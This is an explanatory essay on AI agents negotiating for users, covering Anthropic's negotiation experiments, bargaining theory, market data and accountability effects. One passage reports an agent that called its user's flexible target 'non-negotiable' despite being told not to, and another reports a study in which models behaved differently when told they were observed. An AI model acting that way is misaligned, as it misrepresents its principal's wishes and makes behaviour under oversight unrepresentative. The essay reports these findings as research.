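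In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers represent a client in negotiations while still respecting fair outcomes. The report cited two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to NDTV Profit's summary, Anthropic is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, including how often an agent should seek human guidance and how it can judge whether another AI system is reliable without growing ever more suspicious. According to The Insider's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, the company is also considering how insistent agents should be.

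One option the company is reportedly considering is a digitally signed document that records the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares this to the *mandat* of French law, which the Civil Code has regulated since 1804. A *mandat* lets one person act in another's name, but only within its terms. Clubic notes that the comparison is limited because an AI agent is not a person. Ana could sue a human agent for losses caused by exceeding a mandate, but if an AI agent exceeded one, she would have to seek compensation from the developer or bear the loss herself.

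### Aggressive instructions in Project Deal

If Ana tells her agent to be tough, it may not get her better terms. Anthropic tested this, almost incidentally, in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. One participant wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the buyers would be co-workers. Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

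Each agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In the one run whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

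Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold or to what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the remaining difference was not significant.

The model mattered more. For items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about 20 dollars.

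The two effects are not fully comparable, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways or owned better things. Controlling for the asking price also removes part of the effect being tested, because a high opening demand is part of being firm. The result is best read as showing that a word like "aggressive" had no detectable effect beyond that of the asking price the seller had already given. The test could easily have missed a small effect, since it had 69 people selling items as varied as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

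Project Deal gives two reasons to take mandates seriously. Anthropic says that agents in the real world should check back with their principals, which the agents in the project did not do. One participant's agent also bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a mistake it would have avoided by asking him a single question.

The second reason is less encouraging for people who want principals to set the limits. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus and Haiku agents almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant an even deal. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people cannot tell that a weaker delegate has cost them money, they will struggle to tell whether their own mandate was too soft or too hard, and so to improve the next one.

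### Ruthless agents in Project Swap

Anthropic followed this in September 2026 with a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. According to Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be "ruthless", and the other half were also told to help make sure everyone went home with a book.

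Agents instructed to be cooperative accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as those instructed to be ruthless. But the ruthless agents finished only about 0.02 ahead on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents running on Opus finished about 0.12 ahead of those running on Haiku. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and concluded that the model mattered more than the instructions.

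Two features of the design probably kept the first number small. First, the agents were swapping books, so a ruthless agent could not hold out for another 10 dollars. It could only refuse a swap and look for a better one. Second, the score was calculated from a ranking of the books that Claude had made for each person after the chat. Participants ranked ten books themselves as a check, and Claude's rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, when guessing would have matched half. An agent could therefore bargain ruthlessly for a book its principal didn't much want. Anthropic attributed the market's shortfall mainly to what the agents didn't know about their principals, and said that the agents traded well.

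In both Project Deal and Project Swap, Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff. The participants knew the technology and would see each other again at work, and neither market was especially hostile. Anthropic also charges more for its stronger models, so its finding that they matter most needs independent confirmation.

### Telling an agent how patient to be

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found an instruction that matters a great deal. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The prompts gave both agents the rules, the formulas for their profits and each side's discount factor, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one more round of talks.

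These patience settings accounted for 90% of the differences that the experiment was designed to produce in how the surplus was split. The model's capability, the strength of demand and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model suggests why patience is so powerful. Two sides who know everything about each other take turns proposing how to divide 100 points. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides, the side that proposes first gets about 53 points. If the reduction is 20% for the other side and still 10% for the first, the first side gets about 71. The impatient side accepts less because waiting would hurt it more. In ordinary bargaining, a person's patience is a given, but as Liang and Xu point out, a principal who delegates to an AI agent can choose the agent's patience by telling it to act as if delay reduced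 the value less than it does.

The principal still bears the losses from delay. Suppose an agent told to be very patient gets 70 points after three extra rounds, when it could have had 50 at once. If each extra round actually reduces the deal's value to the principal by 10%, the 70 points are worth about 51, barely more than the 50. If each round reduces it by 20%, they are worth about 36. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so "be as patient as possible" is not a safe instruction.

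### Why the results differ

Liang and Xu varied a number that entered directly into each agent's payoff, while Anthropic's tests mostly varied a description of the agent's manner. An agent can't work out from the word "ruthless" when to refuse 240 dollars. The asking prices in Project Deal, which were numbers, were associated with higher sale prices.

Another difference is that Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, so a patient agent's counterpart had good reason to give way. In Project Deal, nobody announced which agents had aggressive instructions. By Katz's argument about hidden contracts, if Ana privately tells her delegate to be patient, she should expect a smaller benefit than she would from the 90% alone, unless Ben can verify the instruction.

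The percentage also depends on the range of values that Liang and Xu chose for each factor, and a narrower range of patience settings would have produced a smaller figure. The choice of model still matters. When each model bargained against a copy of itself with the same kind of prompt, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Ana could give the same mandate to two companies' agents and get noticeably different prices.

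Capability mattered most for the simplest limit, avoiding a loss. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, even though the prompts included the profit formulas. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. Enforcing a price floor, at least, need not depend on the model's judgement, because ordinary software can block any sale below it.

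Liang and Xu cite a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues that kept the model the same and varied the people giving the instructions. Outcomes still differed substantially from one principal to another. This shows that instructions matter, but not that people get the result they intended. For example, someone who writes "get me a good price, but don't lose the buyer" may not know which of these instructions the agent will act on.

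An evaluation based on the fifth view would therefore have to test more than whether the delegate stays within its limits. It could run the same negotiation under two mandates, one from a seller who needs the money by Thursday and one from a seller who can wait until spring, and check whether the delegate's prices and concessions differ as they should. A delegate that sold at 245 both times would have respected both price floors but followed neither mandate.

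It would also need cases in which the principal says very little, because many people will. If Ana says only "Sell my bicycle", she gives the delegate no minimum price, no target and no rule about when to check with her. The delegate can interview her before it starts, but Project Deal used such interviews and someone still ended up with a second snowboard. The developer's default settles whatever Ana leaves out, including how firm the delegate will be if she doesn't say.

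## How much impasse cannot be avoided

Supporters of agreement count a missed feasible deal against the two delegates, while supporters of firmness say a delegate that never misses one is probably giving too much away. Who is right depends partly on how many feasible deals would fail even if both delegates bargained as well as anyone could. Economists have an exact answer for one simple kind of sale and estimates for some real markets.

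### Why hidden limits cost deals

Suppose Ana would take 200 dollars for her bicycle and Ben would pay 230, but neither knows the other's limit. Ana's delegate asks for 250, because plenty of buyers would pay that. Ben offers 210, because plenty of sellers would take it. If neither moves far enough, the sale fails, though any price between 200 and 230 would have suited both. Both sides have reason to exaggerate, because a side that reveals its limit can lose its surplus. When both do, the deals with little surplus are the most likely to fail.

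In the earlier example of a seller who names one price, only the buyer had a secret. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the case in which both sides have one. They assumed that:

- one seller and one buyer bargain over a single item that they cannot divide, and neither minds risk;
- each knows what the item is worth to them but knows only the odds of the other's value, and the two values are independent;
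- every value within each side's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap;
- nobody takes part who expects to lose by it, and no outsider puts in money.

They proved that under these conditions no procedure can make the item change hands if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does. This includes haggling, sealed bids and anything a computer might run. A broker could copy any such procedure by asking both sides for their values in confidence and then making the moves they would have made themselves. So the proof only has to show that no such broker can close every feasible deal.

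The idea of the proof is that a broker who gets both sides to report their values honestly has to pay out more than it takes in. Suppose Ana's item is worth 0.3 to her and 0.7 to Ben. Ben will understate his value if that lowers his price, so the broker charges him Ana's value, 0.3, which his own report cannot change. For the same reason, the broker pays Ana Ben's value, 0.7. Now neither has a reason to lie, but the broker has paid out 0.4 more than it took in, which is the entire surplus of the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other payments would remove the shortfall. Rules that determine who trades and give both sides a reason to be honest also determine each side's average gain, apart from a constant. Lowering that constant enough to cover the shortfall would make some people expect a loss, so they would not take part.

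### Values from 0 to 1

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A deal is then feasible for half of all pairs. In this case, the theorem only requires that the buyer's value exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average among the pairs that trade. The average difference among all feasible pairs is only 1/3, so some of them have to go without a deal. Leaving out the pairs with the smallest difference loses the least value, and excluding every feasible pair that differs by less than 1/4 raises the average to exactly 1/2.

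| Rules | Smallest difference at which they trade | Feasible deals that close | Surplus kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every feasible deal, with an outside subsidy | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Best possible without a subsidy | 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Most profitable for a broker who controls the sale | 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

Under the best rules without a subsidy, 9/32 of buyer-seller pairs trade, although a deal is feasible for 1/2 of them. About 44% of feasible deals therefore fail. The share of surplus lost is much smaller, because the failed deals would have been worth 0.12 on average, while those that close are worth 0.5. Closing every feasible deal would take an average subsidy of 1/6 per meeting between a buyer and a seller, which is as much as all the deals are worth. A marketplace may not solve the problem, because a broker who sets the rules for its own profit (last row) loses three quarters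 of the feasible deals and, by the same arithmetic, keeps half of the remaining surplus.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already described a simple procedure that reaches the middle row. Buyer and seller each write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, where each side does the best it can against the other, a seller who values the item at *s* writes 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at *b* writes 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.3 writes 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 writes 0.48, so they trade at about 0.47. If the buyer's value is 0.5, the buyer writes 0.42 and they don't trade, even though a deal would have given them a combined gain of 0.2. No equilibrium of any other voluntary procedure would give the two a larger total gain on average.

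### Used cars and eBay

Real buyers' and sellers' values are not spread evenly over the same range, and this changes how much impasse is unavoidable a good deal. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale car auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers and from companies such as banks and rental firms. The seller sets a secret minimum, and if the highest bid falls short of it, the seller and the highest bidder bargain by alternating offers. Because Larsen could not observe anyone's limit, he estimated the spread of buyers' values from the bidding and put bounds on sellers' values using the auction prices they accepted or refused.

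About 35% of the talks failed. For cars that dealers were selling, 17 to 23% of all talks failed even though a deal was feasible, so roughly half of the failures, or somewhat more, were missed deals. These missed deals reduced the surplus by 17 to 23% compared with perfect trading.

Hidden information alone explains little of this. Larsen estimates that the best possible rules would fall only 9 to 59 dollars per negotiation short of perfect trading, and that the real talks fell another 377 to 1,123 dollars short of the best rules. Most sellers valued their cars well below what most buyers would pay, so few deals had gains small enough for the best rules to give them up. Larsen warns that the case of evenly spread values may have little bearing on real markets.

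Larsen offers several explanations for the rest of the loss. The dealers may have settled into an unproductive pattern of bargaining, alternating offers may be a poor procedure, or the best rules may be too complicated to use, since designing them requires knowing how both sides' values are distributed. The last problem might be smaller for software than for car dealers. But Larsen points out that all these obstacles also stem from incomplete information, so the 9 to 59 dollars understates what it costs in practice.

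On eBay, it is less clear how much impasse could have been avoided. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) examined 25.4 million negotiations in which a buyer offered less than the posted price. About 45% ended in a deal, but the offers alone don't show how many of the rest could have. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) used assumptions about how offers relate to values to estimate the minimum share of feasible deals that failed. That minimum was 37% for the median of 36 products and ranged from 18% to 54%. For one popular phone, a deal was feasible in at least 51% of negotiations, but 28% ended in a sale.

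The 37% and the theoretical 44% do not show that eBay's users do about as well as anyone could, because Freyberger and Larsen compare the talks only with perfect trading and do not estimate what the best rules could achieve for these products. There is also evidence that some failures were avoidable. In 2016 eBay's German site began letting people on desktop computers, but not on phones, attach a message to an offer. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) found that this cut the rate of breakdown by 14% among people who used messages because of the change, though the effect was not immediate. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang) found that in phone negotiations over used cars, the best human mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the weakest. The good ones helped people agree sooner and did not push those who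 disagreed to keep going.

### An arbiter that splits the difference

Ana and Ben could each tell a neutral program their limit and let it set the price. The theorem already covers this, since its imaginary broker does the same, but a real example makes the difficulty easier to see. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a program that stands between buyers' and sellers' AI agents. The buyer's spending ceiling goes into a mandate that nobody can alter, and the seller's own code submits a sealed bid. The language models choose neither number, which protects both sides from a model that is too obliging. If the seller's floor is no higher than the buyer's ceiling, the arbiter sets the price halfway between them. (It uses the seller's catalogue price instead of the ceiling when the catalogue price is lower.)

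In Cognizant's example, the seller of a travel package will accept no less than 910 dollars and the buyer will pay no more than 1,000, so the arbiter sets the price at the midpoint, 955. If the buyer had entered 920 instead, the price would have been 915, a saving of 40 dollars. If the seller had entered 980 and the buyer had been honest, the price would have been 990. If both had misstated their limits in this way, the arbiter would have reported that no agreement was possible, even though any price from 910 to 1,000 would have suited them both.

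This is Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure written as code, so we can work out how exaggeration affects it. We assume that each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars and that the catalogue price is too high to matter.

| Who enters their true limit | Feasible deals that close | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Only the seller | 67% | 3.7 | 11.1 |
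| Neither | 56% | 7.0 | 7.0 |

In the second row the buyer enters two thirds of his true limit, which is his best reply to an honest seller. In the third row, both follow the equilibrium formulas above. Two honest principals do better than two who exaggerate, but either one gains by exaggerating if the other is honest.

Cognizant acknowledges that the arbiter has no safeguard against misreported limits, and that the price can reveal information. A buyer who entered 1,000 and paid 955 can work out that the floor was 910, and enter 911 next time. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a later hotel-booking demonstration in which the arbiter restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking, so that an agent cannot find the hotel's floor by trial and error. This restriction does not protect a floor that a completed sale has already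 revealed.

### Proof instead of promises

Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that neither side can check what the other says. AI delegates might change that, by exchanging signed documents or by letting secure hardware inspect them. The delegates would not have to reveal exact limits. If Ana could prove that she would accept 240 dollars and Ben could prove that he would pay it, the ranges of their possible limits would no longer overlap, and a fixed price of 240 would close the deal.

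Ana and Ben cannot easily prove what prices they would accept. The shop could sign its offer, so Ana can show that she need not sell for less than 200. But to show that she would accept 240, she would have to prove that she has no better offer and no sentimental attachment to the bicycle. Ben's 300 reflects how much he wants the bicycle, which no document records. People tend to have more evidence for claims that strengthen their position than for claims that would reassure the other side.

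Secure hardware runs into the same difficulty. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it but fears that the buyer will then take it. If both sides' agents bargain inside hardware that keeps the idea from leaking, the inventor reveals everything, provided the agents are faithful and the hardware is secure enough for what the idea is worth. But an agent can't examine a walk-away point the way it can examine an invention. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that verifiable evidence can distinguish sellers who really don't exploit what they know about a buyer from those who merely promise not to, but only within a clearly defined boundary.

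Full and truthful information doesn't guarantee more deals either. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of ten recent models trade with each other under different levels of disclosure. In one setting, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. When the agents knew only how the buyers' valuations and the sellers' costs ranked, those running on Claude Opus 5.5 realised 95% of the available gains. When they knew everyone's exact figures, they demanded more, and the share fell to 64%. For Grok 4.7, it fell from 97% to 62%.

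In one-to-one bargaining, the effect of knowing both sides' limits depended on the model. Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. When agents were told both exact limits, rather than only whether a deal was feasible, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. A low score can mean either a failed deal or a lopsided one, so these averages don't measure agreement alone. The auction result is easier to interpret. Agents that know each other's limits can each demand the whole surplus, as in Schelling's contest of incompatible commitments.

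An agent may be able to reduce the unavoidable loss by finding more buyers. The theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, and Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, cite a line of results in which the loss shrinks towards zero as the numbers of both buyers and sellers grow. (Their own result relaxes the theorem's assumption about money and shows that perfect trade between two parties is sometimes possible if people would pay more for the item the richer they are.) Larsen estimates that if sellers had bargained with a random buyer instead of the highest bidder, the two sides would have lost 39 to 45% of the surplus, about twice the actual loss. An agent can write to fifty buyers as easily as to one, so Ana's agent might do more for her by looking for a second bidder than by bargaining better with Ben.

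### What agreement rate to expect

The unavoidable share of failures depends on how much the two sides' limits overlap, so no single agreement rate is right for every market. When both sides' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, even the best bargaining rules close only 56% of feasible deals. In the dealers' used-car sales, a rough calculation from Larsen's bounds suggests that the best rules would close something like 85 to 95%, while the real talks closed 74 to 79%. A tester could not reasonably expect 100% from self-interested strangers in either case, but the car dealers clearly had room to improve.

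Delegates can beat these limits if they are more honest than self-interest requires. Larsen cites laboratory experiments in which people did this when they could talk to each other. Two AI agents from the same developer might do so too. But if they close every feasible deal with each other, that may show only that neither exaggerates. The second row of the arbiter table shows what happens to a seller who doesn't exaggerate when the buyer is less scrupulous.

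It is still unclear how much disclosure could raise the rate of agreement, mainly because tests so far have assumed that the disclosed figures are true. Erdogan and colleagues put true values into the prompts, so no agent received a false limit. A better experiment would give people real money and private limits, and let them tell their delegates whatever they liked. Some pairs would haggle without disclosure, some would use a midpoint arbiter, and some could attach evidence that the other side's delegate could check. The researchers would compare the share of feasible deals that closed in each group with the best rate that Myerson and Satterthwaite's method allows for those limits. If the arbiter's advantage disappeared after a few rounds, as people learned to shade their numbers, but the advantage of checkable evidence lasted, the case for building such evidence into these agents would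 be much stronger.

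## Whether answering to someone makes delegates too hard

Experiments with people suggest that negotiators who answer to someone tend to bargain harder than those who don't, and that this sometimes hurts the people they answer to. So even if Ana sets the limits, reads the log of the talks and approves the deal, her delegate may be firmer than she wants.

Suppose again that Ben has offered 240 dollars and the delegate thinks it can get 260. For Ana, holding out is worth it only if the chance of losing Ben is below one in three. But suppose the delegate expects her to read the log and counts looking weak by accepting 240 as a loss of 10 dollars. It will then hold out whenever the chance of losing Ben is below one in two. If that chance is 45%, holding out lowers Ana's average gain from 40 dollars to 33. She may never notice, because more than half the time the gamble works and she sees in the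 log that the delegate won her an extra 20 dollars.

### How large the effect is in people

The psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton thought loyalty to the group was the main reason representatives bargain competitively. Druckman (1993) tested this in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* by pooling 25 years of bargaining experiments. Most were laboratory simulations that took no more than two hours. He expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means a condition had no effect on how far people moved from their opening positions.

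| What made people give less ground | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Preparing a strategy beforehand instead of studying the issues | 0.39 |
| Seeing the talks as a competition | 0.39 |
| Having teammates or other onlookers watch | 0.28 |
| Representing a group instead of oneself | 0.24 |
| Negotiating over large issues instead of small ones | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much people yielded, and one of 0.39 for about 15%. So representing others made people firmer, but less than Blake and Mouton believed and less than planning tactics did.

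The results varied widely around the average. In a 1972 experiment by Richard Klimoski, negotiators whose constituents (the people they represented) would evaluate their performance yielded only slightly less than other negotiators, a correlation of 0.16. Druckman's own 1967 experiment showed almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.05, and he points out that its representatives had no superiors to answer to. The effect was strongest, at 0.53, in an experiment where teammates were present during the bargaining.

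These pressures usually occur together outside the laboratory, so Druckman also compared his results with a simulated conference on industrial emissions, in which scientists and diplomats played the delegates. One group faced several conditions meant to prevent compromise. For example, its members acted as main representatives instead of advisers, prepared strategies, and had heavy media coverage and no deadline in the final stage. The difference between this group and one whose conditions favoured compromise corresponded to a correlation of 0.59, against an average of 0.31 for the pooled experiments. Only some of the group's conditions concern answering to someone, and the participants thought that media coverage had influenced them considerably but that being the main representative had not.

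### Guessing what constituents want

Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton's 1979 paper on negotiators whose constituents watched them is titled *Looking Tough*, which fairly sums up the usual explanation for why delegates bargain hard. Delegates rarely know exactly how firm their constituents want them to be, so they guess that constituents want toughness and bargain partly to be seen as tough.

If this is right, telling delegates what their constituents want should change how they bargain. In *Constituent's Bargaining Orientation and Intergroup Negotiations* (Benton and Druckman, 1974), 80 pairs of female undergraduates bargained over how to divide a reward. Some bargained only for themselves, while others also represented a constituent and were told about her wishes. Druckman later calculated a correlation of 0.26 between whether the constituent was competitive or cooperative and how much the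 representative yielded. That is about the same as the average effect of representing anyone at all.

Constituents often disagree, however, and representatives do not weigh their views equally. In *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (2009), participants negotiated as sellers for a group whose members could be hawks, who wanted competitive bargaining, or doves, who wanted cooperation. A minority of hawks was enough to make the sellers competitive. The sellers became more conciliatory only when every constituent asked for cooperation.

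Sellers responded to the hawks in the same way whether they believed their group would approve the deal by majority vote or only unanimously. Fear of rejection does not explain this well, because a few hawks could not have blocked a majority vote, while a unanimity rule would have given each of them a veto. It also made no difference whether a seller was generally more concerned with others or with himself. The researchers concluded that representatives give hawkish messages more weight.

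Aaldering and De Dreu (2012), in *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, found that representatives reached equally poor agreements whether most of their group was hawkish or only a high-status minority was.

An AI delegate that bargains for a household or a firm could face the same problem. If the sales director wants a high price and three colleagues want the stock sold by Friday, a delegate that has learned human habits might follow the director, even though nobody chose that rule.

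### When accountability helps

In an experiment that Ben-Yoav and Pruitt published in 1984, accountability to constituents lowered joint outcomes when the two negotiators did not expect to work together afterwards, and raised them when they did. This study is the main outlier in Druckman's analysis, with a correlation of −0.46, meaning that the representatives yielded more than people bargaining for themselves. Leaving it out raises the average effect of representing a group from 0.24 to 0.30.

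Accountability may therefore make a delegate try harder to do what it thinks its constituents want. It may assume they want good relations if it expects the two sides to go on working together, but it is more likely to assume they want money if it is selling to a stranger. If so, review does the most harm when the delegate is wrong about what they want.

Answering to a hawkish group can make a delegate serve that group worse. *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* (2018) compared representatives who negotiated over several issues for hawkish or dovish groups. Those with dovish groups reached fewer impasses and got better results for their own side and for both sides combined. A delegate that tries to look tough on every issue can easily miss a trade, like the one in which Ana gets her price and Ben gets his date.

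However, the influence of dovish constituents can also leave a representative open to exploitation, according to *Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (2022), which reports four further experiments.

The effect also depends on what the delegate has to account for. In the two experiments in *Unfixing the Fixed Pie*, some negotiators had to account for how they had negotiated. They were less likely than the others to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and in face-to-face talks they reached more agreements that used the two sides' different priorities. If Ana asks only "What did you get?", she encourages her delegate to protect the price. Asking how it found out what Ben cared about might encourage it to look for trades.

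Accountability can also make it harder for delegates to adjust to a deadline. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* used a version of the game of chicken, in which the worst result comes when neither side gives way. Time pressure made people who bargained for themselves less competitive, but it affected people who answered to constituents differently. A delegate that should soften as the shop's Friday deadline approaches might hold firm because a last concession could look bad.

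### What plays the constituent for an AI agent

Human delegates have careers and reputations, and they feel embarrassed. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that people who negotiated alone became competitive when they had to answer to constituents. In teams, the members shared the pressure, and each felt little responsibility for the outcome. If the effect depends on feeling responsible, it may not carry over to a language model at all. But a model has learned from a great deal of writing by and about human representatives, and it may imitate them.

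Three things could take the constituent's place for a language model. The first is the prompt, which may state that the agent represents Ana and should get her a good deal. The second is the log of the negotiation, which someone may read later. A human employee knows that the boss reads the file, but an agent that starts each negotiation afresh expects a reader only if the prompt mentions one or its training has led it to expect one. The third is the score that developers use in training to reward some ways of bargaining over thousands of practice negotiations.

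The best evidence so far concerns the prompt. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, models played seven negotiation games with and without a user, with the same private information either way. With a user, their opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more aggressive. If offers followed a bell curve, the average opening with a user would be more aggressive than about 62% of those without one. The effect varied a lot from game to game.

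Agents with a user also made significantly smaller concessions in six of the seven games. The exception was CaSiNo, a game about dividing camping supplies, where concessions were larger. On average the agents made 5.0 offers with a user and 2.9 without, so their concessions were smaller partly because they were spread over more rounds. A seller who goes from 290 to 250 dollars in three offers takes two steps of 20, and one who makes five offers takes four steps of 10. Both reach the same price, but the second seller gives an impatient buyer more chances to leave.

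None of this shows that the agents became too hard, and users may well have gained from the extra firmness. Within each model, more aggressive openings went with higher payouts (median correlation 0.39), and smaller concessions went with slightly higher payouts (0.18).

In one more worrying negotiation, a user told the agent that a figure was "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked it not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the counterpart that the target was "non-negotiable". The researchers think that agents with a user are substantially more likely to present flexible preferences as fixed limits. If Ana's agent did this with her target of 270 and Ben's limit was 260, Ben would have good reason to leave, and Ana would lose up to 60 dollars of surplus because of a limit she never set.

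Having a user gives the agent someone to please and another description of what that person wants. Either could make the agent firmer, so the experiment does not establish that accountability caused the change.

The evidence on the other two channels is more indirect. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports 100 debates among language-model agents under five conditions. Agents used a more varied vocabulary when told that university researchers were observing and evaluating them than when told that nobody was monitoring them. Instructions about an audience made their messages longer. Models evidently respond to such statements, but changes in vocabulary and length are weak evidence of whether they would refuse 240 dollars.

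Training can make an agent firmer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small language models trained by reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards whatever behaviour earns a higher score. After training, the models were more willing to hold a favourable position and reject a poor offer, and they conceded mainly on issues that mattered little to their side. In price haggling, the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%. The untrained model often conceded too much when it met resistance, so the change was probably an improvement for the principal. Whether training made the models firmer than a principal would want depends on what the score measured, because a model can't learn to account for the principal's patience if the score leaves it out.

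### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have varied only whether a language-model negotiator expects its principal to read the log, or whether it must justify its deal. It would be fairly easy to run. The agent would sell the same item to the same scripted buyers, with the same price floor, under four versions of the instructions:

- The instructions do not mention any review.
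- Ana will read the log.
- Ana will read the log and the agent must justify the price it got.
- Ana will read the log and the agent must explain how it bargained.

The researchers would test each version with three kinds of principal: one who wants a quick sale, one who wants the highest price and can wait, and one who says only "Sell my bicycle". They would record opening prices, concessions and false claims about limits. They would also count how often the agent lost a feasible deal and how often it held out at a greater risk than Ana had accepted.

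Detecting a rise in lost deals from 20% to 25% by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,100 negotiations for each of the twelve combinations. That is about 13,000 in total, roughly a third more than Liang and Xu ran in their study of patience.

If the agent bargained harder under review only when Ana had said nothing about her wishes, the explanation for human negotiators would fit, and the developer could have the agent ask her one question before it starts. If it bargained harder even when she had asked for a quick sale, review itself would be making her lose deals. Unlike an employer of human negotiators, the developer could then delete the sentence telling the agent that Ana will read its logs, and she could still read every one.

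## How firm language-model negotiators are now

Rewarding firmness helps a model that gives way too easily but harms one that already holds out too long, so a developer needs to know how firm models are before choosing what to reward. Published results seem to conflict. In a trading game, language models made generous offers and accepted most of the ones they received. In a simulated house sale, they stuck to extreme prices. The model with the most aggressive opening offers did best in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations, but in a contest run by MIT researchers, counterparts kept walking away from a ruthless agent.

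These tests measured different parts of a negotiation. Ana's delegate has to choose an opening price, how fast to come down, and which of Ben's offers to accept. It can be firm in one of these and soft in another, and a single firmness score would hide the difference.

### Opening offers

People tend to judge an uncertain value by the first number they hear, which psychologists call an *anchor*. In bargaining, the anchor is usually the first price offered. The meta-analysis described earlier found a strong correlation between people's first offers and the final terms.

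A correlation like that can arise in three ways. Suppose Ana's delegate opens at 290 dollars instead of 260 and gets a better price. Ben may have come to think the bicycle is worth more, which is anchoring in the strict sense. He may have met the delegate halfway without changing his opinion of the bicycle's value. Or the delegate may have opened high because it knew the bicycle was a rare model, and the rarity, not the opening, raised the price. The high opening earns Ana more only in the first two cases.

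Opening offers matter a great deal when language models bargain with each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents running on the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random and told each agent in its prompt which terms were critical, important or flexible for it. A buyer who cared a lot about price should have paid less and given up something else. But in the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price, and depended much more on the first price either side named.

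The researchers show this pattern only for price, which made up 17% of what the buyers cared about. They also let the agents choose their own opening offers, so the result does not distinguish between the three explanations.

Information may explain part of the correlation between opening offers and final terms. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.911 when the buyer proposed first, and a weaker one when the seller did. A buyer who expects strong demand has good reason to both open with and settle on a large order, while a seller's opening can't reveal demand the seller doesn't know.

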